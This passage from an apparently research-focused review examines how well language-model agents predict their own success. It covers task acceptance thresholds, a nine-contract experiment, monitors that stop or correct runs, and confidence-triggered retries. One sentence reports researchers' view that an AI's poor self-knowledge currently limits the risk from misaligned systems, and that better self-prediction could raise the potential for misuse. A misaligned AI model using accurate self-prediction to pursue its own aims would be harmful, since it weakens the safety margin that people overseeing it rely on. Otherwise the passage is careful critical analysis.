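| Accept the ten highest-rated tasks | Earns $6 | Earns $6 | Earns $0 |

The inflated estimates make the fixed threshold useless but do no harm when the agent chooses the best ten. The constant forecast is calibrated but helps with neither decision.

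Choosing the best ten also makes sense only if ten tasks are worth doing. If a success earns $1 and a failure costs $9, even a task with an 80% chance of success loses $1 on average, so the best ten would lose $10 on average. With calibrated estimates, the agent could work out that it should decline them all.

A similar rule applies to asking for help. Suppose a person can always complete the task, and involving them costs h. Asking is then worth G − h, which is more than the agent can expect to earn alone when

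p < 1 − h / (G + L)

If success gains $10, failure loses $90 and asking a person costs $5 of their time, the agent should ask whenever its chance of success is below 95%. Hathidara wants a confidence figure at every step partly so that an agent can choose between acting, abstaining and handing over to a person, although his experiments don't include a person. Thresholds this high are hard to use with stated confidence because models often give only a few round numbers near the top of the scale. If an agent often answers 95%, a small change in the cost of asking could change whether it should ask on a large share of its tasks.

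### Nine contracts in a row

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models make better decisions after failing. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each for one Python exercise from BigCodeBench. A correct solution earned a dollar and an incorrect one cost a dollar. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. The whole history stayed in its context.

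The researchers drew half the contracts from exercises that every model had solved and the other half from exercises that every model had failed. The experiment included each of the 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts once. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every contract, would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the solvable contracts would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

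Most models ranked the contracts only slightly better at the ninth contract than at the first, and several smaller models ranked them worse. Every model remained overconfident, with an average estimate above 50%. Yet the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half by the fifth contract, although its AUROC had not improved and its estimates had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn better from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

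Accepting fewer contracts raises profit only if the model can already rank contracts better than chance. A model that picked half of them at random would still earn nothing. In an invented example, a model accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the others, which earns 2.5 cents per contract. If it raises its threshold until it accepts 65% of the solvable contracts and 35% of the others, it earns 15 cents. Both pairs of rates can lie on the same ROC curve, so the model can earn six times as much without ranking contracts any better.

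The prompt encouraged this change by telling the models to decline contracts they weren't confident about, and that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. The experiment therefore shows that some models can use their failures when told what the failures mean. The task was also easier because all the models had agreed on every exercise selected, so a model only needed to recognize which exercises were hard for models in general, not which were hard for itself.

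### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues find that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their inflated estimates of success. On this account, a model that accepts a contract it will probably fail has overestimated its chances but chosen reasonably based on that estimate.

A rational contractor should accept every contract above some threshold and decline the rest, though the threshold may depend on how much money the contractor has. The researchers grouped each model's decisions by the model's profit so far and found the threshold that best separated acceptances from refusals in each group. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

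The researchers then used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. A contractor whose estimate is exactly at its threshold t should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars, then

t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

which rearranges to

t × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − t) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

A threshold of 80% implies that gaining a dollar is worth a quarter as much as avoiding the loss of one. All the models were risk-averse by this measure, so slightly lower estimates of their chance of success could move many contracts below the threshold.

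The researchers count every model's preference for more money over less as further evidence of rationality, but the rearranged equation guarantees this preference for any threshold between 0 and 100%. The evidence for rationality is the consistency of the thresholds, but this is a weak test for a model that accepts almost everything, because a very low threshold will predict nearly all its decisions. The models also stated their estimate immediately before their decision in the same reply, which could have made the two more consistent than they would be in ordinary work.

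Apparent risk aversion could also be a correction for overconfidence. If a model succeeds on only half the contracts it rates at 80%, declining everything below 80% maximizes its average profit. A model that had learned to discount its own estimates would therefore make the same decisions as a risk-averse one. Comparing each model's threshold with its actual success rate at that level of confidence would help distinguish these explanations.

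Barkan and colleagues infer that AI systems' poor knowledge of their own abilities currently limits the risk from misaligned systems in situations where a failed action would have bad consequences for the system. They also infer that better self-prediction would increase the potential for misuse. They recommend continued testing because calibration could improve quickly.

### Better calibration, same choice of tasks

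In Hathidara's experiments, better calibration did not improve the choice of which tasks to attempt. Before training, his agent succeeded on 20.1% of its household tasks in ALFWorld. Keeping only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps would have raised the success rate to 36.2%. Four versions trained to predict their outcomes had much lower calibration error, but the same selection gave success rates of 34.9% to 36.2%.

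There was little room to improve, because the success rate in the selected half could not have exceeded about 40% even if that half had contained every success. Selecting half the tasks also depends only on how they were ranked, so an operator who used a fixed threshold would have benefited more from the better calibration.

### Choosing tasks or stopping runs

Someone with a limited budget can use predictions to decide which tasks to attempt or which runs to abandon. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these uses by replaying recorded runs. At each turn, a policy picked a task, and the software drew one of that task's recorded runs at random, subtracted its tokens from the budget and counted its outcome. The aim was to solve as many different tasks as possible, so once a task was solved, the policy moved on to others.

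One policy took the tasks in turn. A second ranked them by how often a different model had solved them, divided by their average cost in tokens. A third used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible success rates for each task, draws one at random from each range, and picks the task with the highest draw per token. Each outcome narrows the range for that task. An "oracle" knew every task's true success rate. With two million tokens and the runs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 500 software repairs, the results were:

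| Policy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Each task in turn | 53.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 162.0 |
| Fixed ranking from another model's results | 166.6 |
| Oracle | 172.9 |

The ranking transferred well because the same tasks were hard for both models, with a correlation of 0.86 between their success rates. But transfer can also reduce the number of tasks solved. On the SWE-rebench runs, Thompson sampling solved 52.5 tasks when it started with no information, and 46.1 when it started from other models' results on another collection.

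These figures probably overstate how much an operator could gain. All the policies except taking tasks in turn were given each task's average cost in advance, so part of their lead came from choosing cheap tasks. The replay also assumes that the operator can tell when a task has been solved, which would require reliable tests. Allocation raises the number of tasks solved by leaving hard ones until later, which doesn't help someone who needs a particular hard task done.

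The researchers compared allocation with stopping on 250 tasks, using runs of a second model, Laguna-XS.2. The monitor, their rebuilt version of Automata, could stop a run after five turns. They tuned its threshold on other tasks, and only the tokens a stopped run had already used counted against the budget. Stopping runs without allocation solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocation alone and did no better than taking the tasks in turn. Adding the monitor to Thompson sampling solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks on average, depending on the budget, but none of these losses was distinguishable from zero.

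### Why a monitor has to be so accurate

Abandoning a run makes sense only if its remaining tokens would achieve more elsewhere. Let q be the chance that the run will succeed, c the tokens it still needs, and v the expected number of successes per token from the best alternative. The operator should stop when

q < v × c

For example, suppose a new attempt at the same task takes 100,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time. After 20,000 tokens, stopping is worthwhile only if the current run's chance of success has fallen below 48%. After 50,000 tokens, the chance must be below 30%, because stopping then saves fewer tokens. If the best alternative is a different task that also takes 100,000 tokens but has a 40% chance of success, these limits fall to 32% and 20%.

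A monitor that hardly separates successful runs of a task from failed ones will rarely have strong enough evidence to justify stopping a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of known accuracy, acting after five turns, to measure how good a monitor would need to be. On Laguna-XS.2's runs, adding a monitor to allocation started to help when its within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, or 0.93 with five million. The required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00 if the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks. The early monitors they tested had within-task AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55.

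On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor made no difference until the budget reached 25 million, probably because the allocation policy spends most of a small budget on tasks the model nearly always solves, which leaves few failing runs to stop. These requirements apply to a monitor that acts after five turns and competes with a good method of choosing tasks. An operator who has to attempt every task might benefit even from a less accurate monitor.

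### Stopping later, and keeping the work

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) did save tokens by stopping runs. Their monitor is a small language model that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on each run's final outcome and on how many of the bug's tests the code passed at each point. They also trained it to rank successful runs above failed runs of the same task at a similar stage. Runs could last up to 100 steps, and the monitor raised no alarm in the first 20.

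The researchers set the monitor so that it would stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, this saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of the tokens used by four agents. The saving was largest for Qwen3.6-27B, but a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4% of that agent's tokens, more than half as much as the monitor saved.

Saving these tokens would also mean completing fewer tasks. Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of its tasks without a monitor, so losing one success in twenty would reduce this by about 3.3 percentage points. It would still solve about 19% more tasks per token, because it would keep 95% of its successes while using 79.6% of the tokens. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the operator has other tasks that could use the saved tokens.

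To recover some of the lost successes, Wang and colleagues restarted the stopped runs. Each new run had no record of the earlier reasoning, but it could inspect the code changes and apply or discard them. Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose from 66.6% to 71.8% with a threshold that stopped about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting the same runs from scratch raised it only to 66.8%.

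Restarting from scratch raised the success rate by only 0.2 points, which suggests that the alarms carried little information about individual attempts. If an alarm reflected only the difficulty of the task, the stopped run and its replacement would have the same chance of success, and restarting would leave the overall success rate unchanged on average. The result is close to that, though a single comparison can't rule out a modest signal. Because restarting from scratch gained so little, most of the 5.2-point gain came from keeping the earlier edits. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites earlier work in which continuing a run did better than a fresh start with the same number of tokens.

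Restarts also used more tokens than the monitor saved. When the threshold stopped about 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, three agents solved 3 to 4 percentage points more tasks but used 20.5% to 36.9% more tokens. The monitor can save computation or help solve more tasks, but these experiments don't show a setting that does both.

The token savings are compatible with the replay results. Wang and colleagues' monitor waited for at least 20 steps, while the one in the replay acted after five turns. Wang and colleagues also compared stopping runs early with letting every run finish, while the replay compared it with choosing better tasks. A monitor can improve on letting every run finish by recognizing hard tasks late in the run, but a good allocation policy would not have started many of those tasks.

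### When a warning makes the agent worse

An operator can also try to correct a run instead of ending it. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) tested this with a critic, a small model that predicted failure after each step with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The software could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions.

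The table shows the success rate without intervention, followed by the best result from four versions of the method. Besides HotPotQA and ALFWorld, the tests included GAIA, a set of varied tasks for a general assistant.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

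Even the best version never improved on the baseline for HotPotQA or GAIA, and it severely reduced MiniMax-M2.1's performance. On ALFWorld, where the agents usually failed, Qwen-3-8B gained 2.8 points (p = 0.014). That p-value is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the researchers had four versions to choose from.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with three rates. Let f be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

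f × r − (1 − f) × d

which is positive when

f > d / (r + d)

This has the same form as the rule for accepting a task, with r as the gain and d as the loss. Intervention turned MiniMax-M2.1's successes into failures at 7.3 times the rate that it turned failures into successes, so it would help only if the model failed on at least 88% of tasks. The model failed on 36% of HotPotQA tasks.

The researchers recommend a trial on 50 tasks before anyone deploys such a critic. In the trial for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%, so by their rule the critic should help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the full test confirmed that the critic helped.

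The formula counts outcomes, so it always gives the right answer for the runs that supplied its rates, but a small trial may not predict later results. At a success rate of 10.7%, 50 tasks produce only about five successes per round of runs, which is very few for estimating how often intervention disrupts a success.

The two rates also include ordinary variation between runs. Suppose every task had the same 10.7% chance of success and the intervention had no effect. A second round of runs would still appear to recover 10.7% of the failures and disrupt 89.3% of the successes. The net change in success would correctly be zero, but neither rate would measure the effect of intervening. A control that repeated the runs without a critic would show how much of each rate is due to chance.

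Vasudev and colleagues conclude that how the agents reacted to correction mattered more than the critic's accuracy. They estimate that even perfect failure prediction would have raised success by only 4 to 8 points, because the interventions disrupted the work. The critic's AUROC may also overstate its accuracy, since it pools 1,372 steps from only 21 test tasks and could partly reflect task difficulty and position in the run.

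These results are compatible with the savings that Wang and colleagues report, because Vasudev and colleagues measured success, which stopping runs at the 5% setting would also have reduced. When Wang and colleagues did increase success, they let a new run use the old edits if it chose to, and did not interrupt the agent mid-reasoning. They also tried sending the agent feedback during the run, which helped a weak agent but reduced the success rate of a strong one. The formula predicts this if recovery and disruption rates were similar for both agents, because a strong agent has more successes to lose.

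### Retrying after a low final score

On web research, stated confidence predicted success much better at the end of a run than during it. Li and colleagues therefore compared two published methods, one that intervenes during the run and one at the end. With AUQ, the agent stops to reflect and replan whenever its confidence falls below 80%. With BrowseConf-Neg, the agent finishes its run and, if its final confidence is below 90%, starts again after being told that its previous answer was probably wrong. It can make up to ten attempts.

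Retrying after the run gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three question sets. Accuracy also rose with each additional attempt allowed.

This is partly because confidence separated failures from successes better at the end of a run than at the halfway point. At the halfway point, confidence was below 90% in an average of 96% of the runs that failed, but also in most of those that succeeded. Intervening whenever confidence was below 90% would have interrupted about 93% of all runs. At the end, confidence was below 90% in about 54% of runs. Of these runs, 88% had failed, and they included 76% of all failures. Reflection during the run may also add little because these agents often change direction without being told to.

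The 90% threshold works even though the agents are overconfident, because the operator only needs a cut-off that separates most good answers from most bad ones. The operator needs runs with known outcomes to find that cut-off, and may have to adjust it for another model.

Li and colleagues do not describe a comparison with retries that ignore confidence. If an agent retried runs at random and each new answer replaced the old one, its accuracy would stay the same on average. The improvement therefore suggests that final confidence identified answers worth replacing, that the hint that an answer was wrong helped the agent find a better one, or both. Giving the same hint after randomly chosen runs would help separate these two effects.

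About one in eight of the runs below the threshold already had the right answer, so the hint is sometimes false and the retry steers the agent away from a correct answer. Retrying still raises accuracy as long as more than about 12% of the new answers are correct, which is well below the average success rate of 38%. But the questions that trigger a retry are harder than average, and every retry requires a whole new run.
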